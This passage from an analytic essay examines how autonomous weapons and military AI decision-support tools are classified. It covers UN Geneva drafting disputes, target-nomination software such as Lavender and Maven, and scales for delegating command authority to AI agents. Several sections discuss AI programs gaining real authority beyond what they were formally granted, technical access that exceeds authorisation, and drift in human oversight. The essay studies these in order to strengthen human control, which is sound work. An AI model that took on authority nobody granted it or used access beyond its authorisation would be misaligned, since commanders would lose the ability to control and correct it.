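Approval is the step closest to what most people mean by choosing a target, and armed forces name an officer responsible for it. But this officer has approved only a munition, a rectangular area and a one-hour period. Which radar the munition destroys is not determined until its seeker locks on to one.

### One strike, two classifications

If selection happens when the commander approves the list, the munition is not autonomous, because people picked two particular radars and the machine chose only which one to hit and when. A Pentagon lawyer could reach the same result by treating the pair as a "specific target group" that an operator had selected, which would make the munition semi-autonomous. If selection happens at the lock, as it does under the ICRC's broad definition, the same munition is autonomous.

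The case gets harder if the enemy switches on a spare radar beside the clinic, inside the rectangle, before either of the northern radars transmits. The seeker compares signals with a stored description and has no record of which radars are on the list, so it dives on the spare. The munition has worked exactly as designed, though a defender of the list could call this an accident, like a bomb that misses.

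The list records what the staff wanted to hit, and the target description in the seeker determines what the munition can hit. If engineers programmed the munition to attack only within fifty metres of the two listed positions, the listed targets and the possible targets would be nearly the same, and it would be fair to say that people had selected the targets. Without that limit, the munition chooses among objects that nobody has listed. An inspector could therefore learn more by comparing the list with what the munition can hit than by arguing over when selection happens.

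### Ekelhof's argument

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, thinks it is a mistake to judge control at the moment a weapon is released. She made this case in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Naval War College Review, 2018) and developed it in later work. In her view, people debating autonomous weapons imagine one operator facing one weapon and ask how much control that person has. In real operations, armed forces distribute control over many people and several phases.

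In the strike on the command post, the pilot flies above cloud, releases a bomb that steers to stored coordinates, and never sees the building. The pilot controls very little at release. By then, analysts have worked out what the building is for, a lawyer has reviewed the attack, specialists have chosen a bomb and an angle to spare the clinic, and a commander has approved the result. A rule that counted only control in the cockpit would reject this strike despite the careful review, and might accept one in which a pilot glanced at a screen and fired.

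The usual reply, as with the "wider loop", is that a process can be spread across many people without any of them choosing the object that the weapon strikes. In the command post case, everyone worked on the same building, and the bomb flew to it. With the loitering munition, analysts studied two radars, specialists considered a type of emission, and an officer approved a rectangular area and an hour. None of them decided to attack the radar beside the clinic, though all of them may have done their jobs well.

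Ekelhof's account of how control works still holds despite this reply, but it can't serve as a general defence of autonomous weapons. Many people may share the choice of a target, at different steps, provided that an investigator can trace one object from the first analyst to the explosion. Where people dealt only with a category and an area, the machine linked them to a particular object.

### What "identify" would add

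In September 2025, the Chair's draft at the Geneva talks covered systems that can "select and engage" a target. According to Varella, several delegations supported this wording, but a few insisted on restoring "identify", which earlier drafts had contained. Governments soon proved to mean different things by "identify".

Some took "identifying" to mean recognising a person or object that matches the weapon's target profile, while others seemed to take it to mean developing the profile. Two academic organisations at the meeting, the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and the University of Utrecht, pointed out the difference and warned that the second meaning would radically narrow the text.

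The loitering munition recognises radar emissions, so under the first meaning it identifies its target and stays in the category. Under the second meaning it identifies nothing and falls outside it, because engineers wrote the description it uses. The same would be true of most other weapons that follow a profile written by people, and the ICRC objected on these grounds. Under the second meaning, the category would hold only machines that decide for themselves what kinds of thing to attack, which are nearly as hypothetical as those in the old British definition.

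Under the first meaning, "identify" adds little, because a weapon can hardly select a radar without recognising one. Its supporters still saw some value in it. Italy told the final session in August 2026 that a weapon should use autonomy in all three functions to count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That would exclude a weapon that relies on a person to identify targets.

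South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify", to add some certainty and help with accountability. This would be sensible as a rule for using weapons, but it could backfire in a description of which weapons the rules cover. A crude munition that attacked anything warm would not positively identify its targets, so the rules might not apply to it at all.

As a compromise, the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 added the verb "identify" and included a clause to rule out its narrow meaning. The clause keeps a system in the category even when a person sets the target's parameters. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that a few observers at a January meeting still thought the compromise inadequate.

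The wording under discussion in August 2026 was clearer. A system would still count if a human being designed, programmed or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". If people can write the whole profile and the weapon still counts, "identify" can hardly mean writing the profile. China wanted to delete the sentence, arguing that it might bring in missiles. Deleting it would have reopened the narrow reading of "identify". The Chair strongly cautioned against removing parts of the package, and the sentence stayed.

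### "A specific group of targets"

The next sentence of the subparagraph excludes a system from the category when the personnel "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target, or group of targets, that the system will engage. This accommodates part of Ekelhof's point, because the personnel include planners, who may choose a target days before launch. The list leaves out the engineers who wrote the weapon's software, so their choices don't count as selecting a target.

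The problem was the word "group". Pakistan pointed out that, in practice, people define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all launchers on the coast" counted as a group, the second sentence would undo the first, and a munition that searched a wide area for days and chose its own targets would not be covered. The Chair suggested "specific group of targets" to make the limit clear. The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets" because it feared governments could read the Chair's phrase as covering "tanks in general". Switzerland gave the example of all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period.

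Bangladesh said that under the ICRC's word order a person would have to determine each target within the group. The Chair had rejected that word order for nearly the same reason, since it would treat the group's members as individual targets and make the word "group" superfluous. Russia also rejected it, and Mexico proposed dropping "group" and writing "the specific target or targets". The dispute was mainly about whether a commander who approves an attack on a formation has chosen each vehicle in it.

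On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the Chair recorded an understanding that settles the easier cases. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they identified. If the system determines which objects to attack within a category or class, the system still falls within the characterisation. Nobody objected when the Chair invited comments, but the understanding explains the text and is not part of it.

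This gives clear answers for the two extreme cases on the coast road. If analysts find four launchers parked in a quarry and an officer sends a munition to hit one of those four, people have determined the group, and the system falls outside the characterisation. If the officer sends the munition to hit any launcher it finds between the bridge and the port, the system falls inside. The Chair's example closely resembles the Pentagon's idea of a target group, which may help explain how the United States could accept the phrase.

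The understanding doesn't settle the case of a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The personnel determined the group, but if the drones can't tell its vehicles from another unit's, the drones seem to belong with the weapons that choose within a class. The operators would probably say that they had already chosen the targets themselves.

### How long a choice lasts

Brazil raised a related difficulty about loitering munitions. The exclusion was meant to exempt fire-and-forget weapons, such as missiles that home on a target after the crew has turned away. Such a missile flies for a short time, so the crew knows roughly what the situation will be when it arrives. A munition that could loiter for hours or even days might have an equally specific target and still strike in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Brazil therefore proposed that people should also have to determine "the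 time and circumstances of the engagement".

Ireland supported the change, arguing that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the wider the area it covers. The United Nations transcript for that afternoon shows that the Chair added "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion in a revised draft. Under that wording, the munition sent to the quarry would fall outside the category only if people had also determined when it would strike. Without it, the officer's choice of the four launchers would be enough to exclude the munition, even if it waited until the next afternoon to strike.

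A target can also stop being lawful while the weapon waits. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A munition that correctly identified the bus would still hit a civilian object. The ICRC therefore wanted to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are much less likely to change status.

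That limit would help with the radars and launchers, but it wouldn't protect the clinic next to one of them. This also shows that selecting a target means judging both that it is the object people meant and that attacking it is still lawful. A planner can make the first judgement well in advance, but the second can go out of date within minutes.

### Software that nominates targets

The machines described so far have been weapons. A target-nomination system is software that searches intelligence data and proposes targets for people to approve. Suppose a program at headquarters examines every image of the coast and proposes thirty trucks as launchers, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. In the five-step table, the program has fixed the trucks' positions and drafted the target list, while the officer still approves each attack.

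The loop terms would place this officer in the loop, and neither Directive 3000.09 nor the definitions built on critical functions would count the program as an autonomous weapon. But by the ICRC's own account of selection, the program has done most of the selecting. In Geneva, Australia understood the text not to cover decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. The schemes that grade stages separately would give the program a high level for analysis and perhaps level 5 for the decision, but the grade is the same whether the officer checks thirty proposals a day or three hundred.

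Contracts make similar distinctions. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the American AI company Anthropic, whose terms bar the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. A rival contract with OpenAI reportedly bars using its system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or policy requires human control. As she describes them, neither restriction would stop a model from proposing targets to an officer.

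In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning programs had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. She said that people checked the results. Her command had also tried software that recommended an order of attack and the best weapon, and found that it frequently fell short of human planners. By her account, software was useful for one of the five steps, finding targets, but poor at another, matching weapons to them.

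The Israeli military said on its website in November 2023 that a program called Habsora, "the Gospel", rapidly produces recommendations for an intelligence analyst, and that the aim is for these to match the identification a person makes. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of another system, Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, that officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that some spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

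Varella reports that American forces continued to use Claude in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. This doesn't establish that the model proposed any targets there.

In the official accounts, people approve what the software proposes, but this does not show who is selecting targets in practice. A better indication would be how often officers reject a proposal, compared with how often the software is wrong. If a program is wrong about thirty of three hundred trucks and the officers reject two, they are approving at least twenty-eight mistakes, and the program is in effect choosing the targets. The officers are choosing if they reject about thirty, and mostly the right ones. Neither military is known to have published such figures.

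## Which frameworks separate one engagement from command of forces?

An officer who catches a program's mistakes still chooses which trucks to attack, but only from those that aircraft can reach in time. Whoever sent the aircraft has already narrowed that choice. If software sent them, people could approve every strike even though no person had directed the campaign.

In March 2026 the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote on X that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him at the start of its study of decision-support software such as the Maven Smart System, which major American headquarters now use. In one demonstration, an Army corps used Maven and 20 people to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Cooper's promise covers engagement authority, so it would be just as true of a force whose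 squadrons took their orders from a program.

### Four criteria

A classification that separates the two kinds of authority should meet four criteria:

1. It can describe a system that commands but never fires.
2. It can tell apart two systems that are equally free to fire but control unequal forces.
3. It measures the scope of a decision: how many units it commits, over what area, for how long, and how easily somebody can undo it.
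4. It records who approves the decision at each tier of command.

Suppose one program assigns tasks to four drones, another assigns tasks to four squadrons, and an officer approves every shot in both cases. Neither program can fire on its own, but a bad order from the one that controls the squadrons could cause far greater losses. An investigator would also want to know whether a commander approved that order, could have stopped it, or only learned of it afterward.

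These criteria are strict for schemes designed for other purposes. The ICRC wrote its definition to identify weapons, so the definition can fail all four criteria and still serve that purpose. The failure matters when a government uses such a scheme as its main limit on military AI.

### Five systems under fourteen schemes

Five systems from the coastal operation test the schemes:

- The ship's gun is in automatic mode, and a sailor can stop it.
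- The loitering munition searches a rectangle of land for an hour and dives on the first radar that transmits.
- The drone group has four armed drones. An officer names four launchers, and the drones settle which of them attacks which launcher. They report the division as they set off, and the officer can recall any of them.
- The ranking tool is a headquarters program that puts 300 possible targets in order. An officer must approve each target before anyone attacks it.
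- The force assigner is hypothetical. For ten days it sends crewed squadrons and drone units to their areas and tasks, reporting each order after issuing it. The air component commander can countermand its orders, and an officer approves every shot.

In the rows with number scales, the scores for the gun and the munition concern the choice of target. The other scores concern the division of targets, the ranking, and the assignment of units. All the scores are rough judgements.

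| Scheme | Ship's gun | Loitering munition | Drone group | Ranking tool | Force assigner | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In, on or out of the loop | On | Out | In for targets, on for their division | In | In for shots, on for orders | Command without firing, if applied to orders |
| Directive 3000.09 | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not covered | Not covered | None |
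| Ten levels, decision stage | 6 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | Command without firing |
| NASA's OODA scale, act step | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Command without firing |
| Autonomous Control Levels | No level | 1 | Group tactical goals | No level | No level | Unequal forces, in part |
| ALFUS | No score | No score | Higher mission score for collaboration | No score | No score | Unequal forces, in part |
| Mitchell Institute levels | No level | Mission 3 | Teaming 4 | No level | No level | Unequal forces, in part |
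| Spacecraft levels, by analogy | No match | No match | 4 | 3 | 4 | Command without firing; unequal forces and approver, in part |
| Critical functions and the UN text | Autonomous | Autonomous | Outside | Outside | Outside | None |
| Three dimensions | Supervised; fires | Unsupervised; selects and fires | Supervised; divides targets | Advises; ranks targets | Supervised; assigns units | Command without firing |
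| SIPRI's families | Targeting | Targeting | Interoperability | Not covered | Not covered | None |
| Horowitz's three types | Platform | Munition | Outside | Outside | Planning system, if covered | Unequal forces, in part |
| Cognitive echelons | Vehicle operator | Vehicle operator | Team leader | Mission commander | Mission commander | Command without firing; unequal forces and approver, in part |
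| At rest or in motion | In motion | In motion | In motion | At rest | At rest | Command without firing |

None of the fourteen schemes measures scope. Those that meet the criterion on unequal forces "in part" can distinguish one machine from a team, or a team from a headquarters, but not a headquarters with two squadrons from one with twenty.

### Disputed cells

The munition could also count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, depending on when the target is selected, but neither label changes if the officer launches forty munitions instead of one. Whether ALFUS covers the munition is also debatable, because the framework excludes missiles, and the munition explodes like a missile but flies for hours like an unmanned aircraft.

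The drone group falls outside the critical-functions test because the officer named all four launchers. No person chose which launcher each drone would attack, but the officer knows exactly which four are under attack, which answers the ICRC's main worry. The classification is less clear under the United Nations text if the drones can also search for other launchers on their own, because that text goes by capability, whether or not anybody uses that mode.

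The ranking tool is the hardest of these cases. As most schemes are worded, it has no authority, since a person accepts or rejects every target. But if the air component has only enough aircraft to attack 40 targets tonight, the officer might start at the top of the list of 300, reject five, approve 40 and stop. The ranking has then ruled out the other 255 for the night, and these may include the launcher closest to the transports' route.

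Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, takes the distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, and adds that a system that proposes the options can gain real authority while managers keep the final sign-off. The officer therefore has formal engagement authority, and the tool has some of the real authority. The tool also has a little real authority over forces, because planners send aircraft to where the approved targets are. "Outside" is the correct entry under the critical-functions test, but it shouldn't be taken to mean that the tool has no influence over these decisions.

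A headquarters could measure the tool's influence by showing the officer twenty targets picked at random from the 255 it ranked lowest. If the officer would have approved several of them ahead of targets near the top, the tool is making choices that the officer would have made differently. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks, reviewers' approval means little without adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. An officer with 45 targets to check in an hour has 80 seconds for each.

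### A human approves every shot

The most useful difference between the schemes is in how they treat the force assigner. Those that classify weapons or vehicles have no category for it, so a government that relied on them would have no rule for a program that commands its squadrons. The program on the server does the planning, and the drones could be simple aircraft that follow programmed routes. Working together towards one aim therefore doesn't justify giving the drones a high Autonomous Control Level, such as group strategic goals.

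In loop terms, a human is in the loop for every engagement but only on the loop for orders, and even the second part is uncertain. If the program sends a squadron north at 20:00, a commander who reads the report at 20:10 can easily turn the aircraft back. By 20:50 they are close to the radars, and even if they are recalled, the enemy may already have seen where the attack was coming from. A commander who reads the report the next morning is out of the loop. A shot can either be stopped or not, but an order gradually becomes harder to undo, and the three loop positions don't capture that.

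The graded schemes can describe the program, but they give it the same grade as the drone group. The program directs an air force for ten days, while the drone group divides four launchers among four drones for perhaps twenty minutes.

Horowitz's description of a planning system fits the force assigner best, but his definition does not. The Defense Science Board's echelons describe the case most clearly, with software in the mission commander's row and people in the vehicle operator's row. But that entry does not show how large the operation was or whether a commander had to approve the plan.

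### Decision rights

Researchers who study command start from organisations instead of weapons. In 2006 the NATO research group SAS-050 reported on the "C2 approach space" (C2 means command and control), which has three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights (who may decide what), the patterns of interaction (who communicates with whom) and the distribution of information (who knows what). A force is near one corner of this space if one general decides everything, subordinates only report upwards and few people see the whole picture. It is near the opposite corner if its units make their own decisions, talk freely to one another and share what they know.

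*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI agents. It finds cycles like the OODA loop insufficient because they follow a single decision-maker and leave out the limits of authority and the interactions between echelons. It argues that AI agents shift a headquarters along all three dimensions at once, often without anyone explicitly deciding that they should.

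Before the force assigner is introduced, for example, the air component's planners assign the squadrons and know why each unit is going where it is. A squadron leader who thinks an order is foolish can telephone one of them. Afterwards, the program is authorized to assign the squadrons. The leaders receive their orders from it and have less reason to talk to the planners, who know less about the reasons for each assignment.

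The other systems fit on the same list of rights. The gun and the munition take over a right to fire, and the drone group takes over the right to match drones to launchers. The ranking tool takes over no formal right but changes what the officer knows. Engagement authority is then one right among many, and the Norwegian defence researchers Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker treat it that way. They suggest that commanders may need to delegate it to the pilots of stealth fighters, and must then weigh the advantages and disadvantages of sharing information. A pilot who keeps radio silence to stay hidden can't tell headquarters much, so delegating the decision may also change who has the information.

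The model therefore meets the criterion on command without firing, and it can record which tier holds each right. It handles scope less well, because "the right to assign squadrons" could mean two squadrons or twenty unless someone specifies the number.

### A model made for people

The researchers built the model for human organisations, where whoever holds a right can also answer for using it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. A program can make decisions under delegated authority, but a court martial cannot try it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. By that standard, a general who lets a program assign squadrons has delegated only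 part of the job, and the record needs to name a person who answers for each right the program holds.

Programs can also gain influence that nobody granted them. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses which sources to query affects what the commander can know, and they count this choice as a decision right. If the force assigner stopped consulting a coastguard station because the station's reports had been vague, it would have made an intelligence decision that was not on any list of delegated rights.

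Later work on the model has a similar limit. CCRP's *SAS065 C2 maturity levels*, from a Pentagon research programme on command, describes organisations whose members interact more often as they mature, and move from exchanging information towards shared awareness and social ties. That makes sense for a human staff, but software could send ten squadrons a thousand messages an hour without anybody understanding the operation better.

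Hepworth and colleagues draw on mission command, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes close supervision of fairly simple machines, and that people will increasingly need to command machines instead of controlling them. They list four functions of mission command: setting the intent, settling roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. In the fifth case, the program takes over much of the settling of roles and relationships when it decides which unit does what, and the joint force commander keeps the other three functions. This describes the case more exactly than "a human in the loop" or "a machine in command". Hepworth and colleagues don't assume that machines are ready for the role, and they rate them "Yes and No" on several principles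 of mission command because the answer depends on the machine's task and its place among people.

Richard and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that come close to the fifth case. One is an adviser that tracks every unit in a theatre and proposes new assignments to the commander. It adds units to its recommendations as they come under the command, so its scope can grow while its role stays the same. The other coordinates the strategic, operational and tactical levels, adjusting priorities and resource assignments without waiting for requests from each level. Richard and colleagues don't say whether anyone must approve those adjustments. If nobody must, the system would hold authority over forces.

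### Levels of delegation for AI agents

Most general scales for AI agents share the weakness of the Autonomous Control Levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several of these scales and notes that most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on tests of its capability. In one scale, adapted from the levels for driverless cars, level 2 is an AI system that can conduct a range of automated tasks. That level could include both a program that assigns squadrons and one that books meeting rooms.

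*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on commercial supply chains, distinguishes delegated decision authority from autonomy. It ranks systems that distribute and synchronise work across several actors as the most influential. By that ranking, the force assigner would come above the gun, whereas a scale of firing autonomy would put the gun first. However, influence over deliveries is a weak guide to what a military order puts at risk.

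*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has the most useful scale for the five systems, as part of a scheme called TGP. The scale isn't specifically military, and the paper doesn't present its levels as universal. An agent at A0 may only observe. At A1 it may analyse and propose, at A2 it may act once a person has approved, and at A3 it may act by itself within set bounds. At A4 it may also delegate limited authority to others.

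The ranking tool would be at A1. The gun and the munition would both be at A3, so the scale would not show that the sailor can stop the gun. The drone group is harder to place, because four drones that agree among themselves would each be at A3, while a lead drone that gave the others their targets would be at A4, even though the same launchers would be hit.

The scale works best for the force assigner if it is applied separately to assigning units and to firing, because a single answer about a human's place in the loop would hide the difference between them. The program is at A4 for assigning units, since each order gives a squadron leader some freedom to choose routes and timing. It is at A0 for firing, because people choose the targets and release the weapons.

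A4 alone doesn't distinguish a lead drone from a program that runs an air campaign. But TGP also sets bounds on what an agent may do, and a commander could write the scope into them. An entry for the force assigner might read, "A4 for the two fighter squadrons and the drone unit, inside the coastal region, for one night at a time, with the air component commander able to countermand." This entry specifies the units, area, duration and person who can intervene, and it would meet the fourth criterion if each tier had its own entry. It would still need a note on reversibility, such as the latest time the commander could recall the aircraft without losing surprise.

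*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), by Brazilian researchers, varies an AI agent's permissions with the level of war. An agent in administrative work has the most freedom, but it only produces reports and analyses. At the strategic level, an agent may draw up analyses and scenarios, but generals and the defence ministry decide. At the operational level, which covers a whole theatre, it may propose courses of action that the operational commander must approve. At the tactical level, it may give alerts and suggestions, but people directly control anything that affects weapons.

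The Brazilian rules give the clearest answer to who approves at each tier. They also tie autonomy to what a decision commits, giving the agent the least freedom where the stakes are highest. But they are rules rather than a classification. They would permit the ranking tool and forbid the force assigner, and they have no label for a headquarters that broke them. A ministry could start from these rules to limit its own use of AI, but it would need TGP's levels to know how its allies used AI.

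Any of these records can be wrong about what a system does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a program's technical access may exceed its authorisation. If the force assigner's account on the military network can also send orders to the jamming squadron, the entry limiting it to fighters and drones records only what was intended. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, describes a similar gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises before anyone can step in. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from a research institute at the US National Defense University, adds that authority moves into system design and policy as autonomy increases. The record should therefore also name the person who set the system's bounds, perhaps months earlier.

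### Whether command needs a scale of its own

A sceptic could reply that command does not need its own scale because it ends in engagements: armed forces move squadrons in order to attack or to be able to attack. If a person approves every shot, the program's orders cannot kill anyone without human consent, so a good scale for engagements already covers the moment that matters. A further scale would also mean more forms for staffs that are trying to work faster. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, for example, calls for smaller, AI-enabled staffs, arguing that traditional ones are too slow to face China.

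A careful officer will refuse unlawful strikes, but an officer who approves shots can refuse only those the program proposes. Suppose the program predicts an attack from the north and sends every fighter there, while enemy launchers drive south towards the transports' route. The officer can reject every strike in the north and still have no aircraft in the south. The launchers can then fire on the transports without anyone on the commander's side having had an engagement there to approve or refuse.

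Sound approvals can also add up to a decision that nobody made. Suppose the air component has 60 anti-radar missiles for the ten days. On each of the first two nights, the program sends out enough aircraft to fire 24 of them. Several officers share the approvals, and every shot is lawful and sensible. On the third morning, 12 missiles remain for the other eight nights. Nobody approved using four-fifths of the stock in two nights, and a record of engagements would list only 48 correct decisions.

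The sceptic has a point that command doesn't need a scale of its own, since levels A0 to A4 can grade the right to assign units as well as the right to fire. But it does need a separate entry, with limits suited to what the program commits. For example, a limit of fifteen missiles a night would have required the program to ask a person for permission on the first evening.
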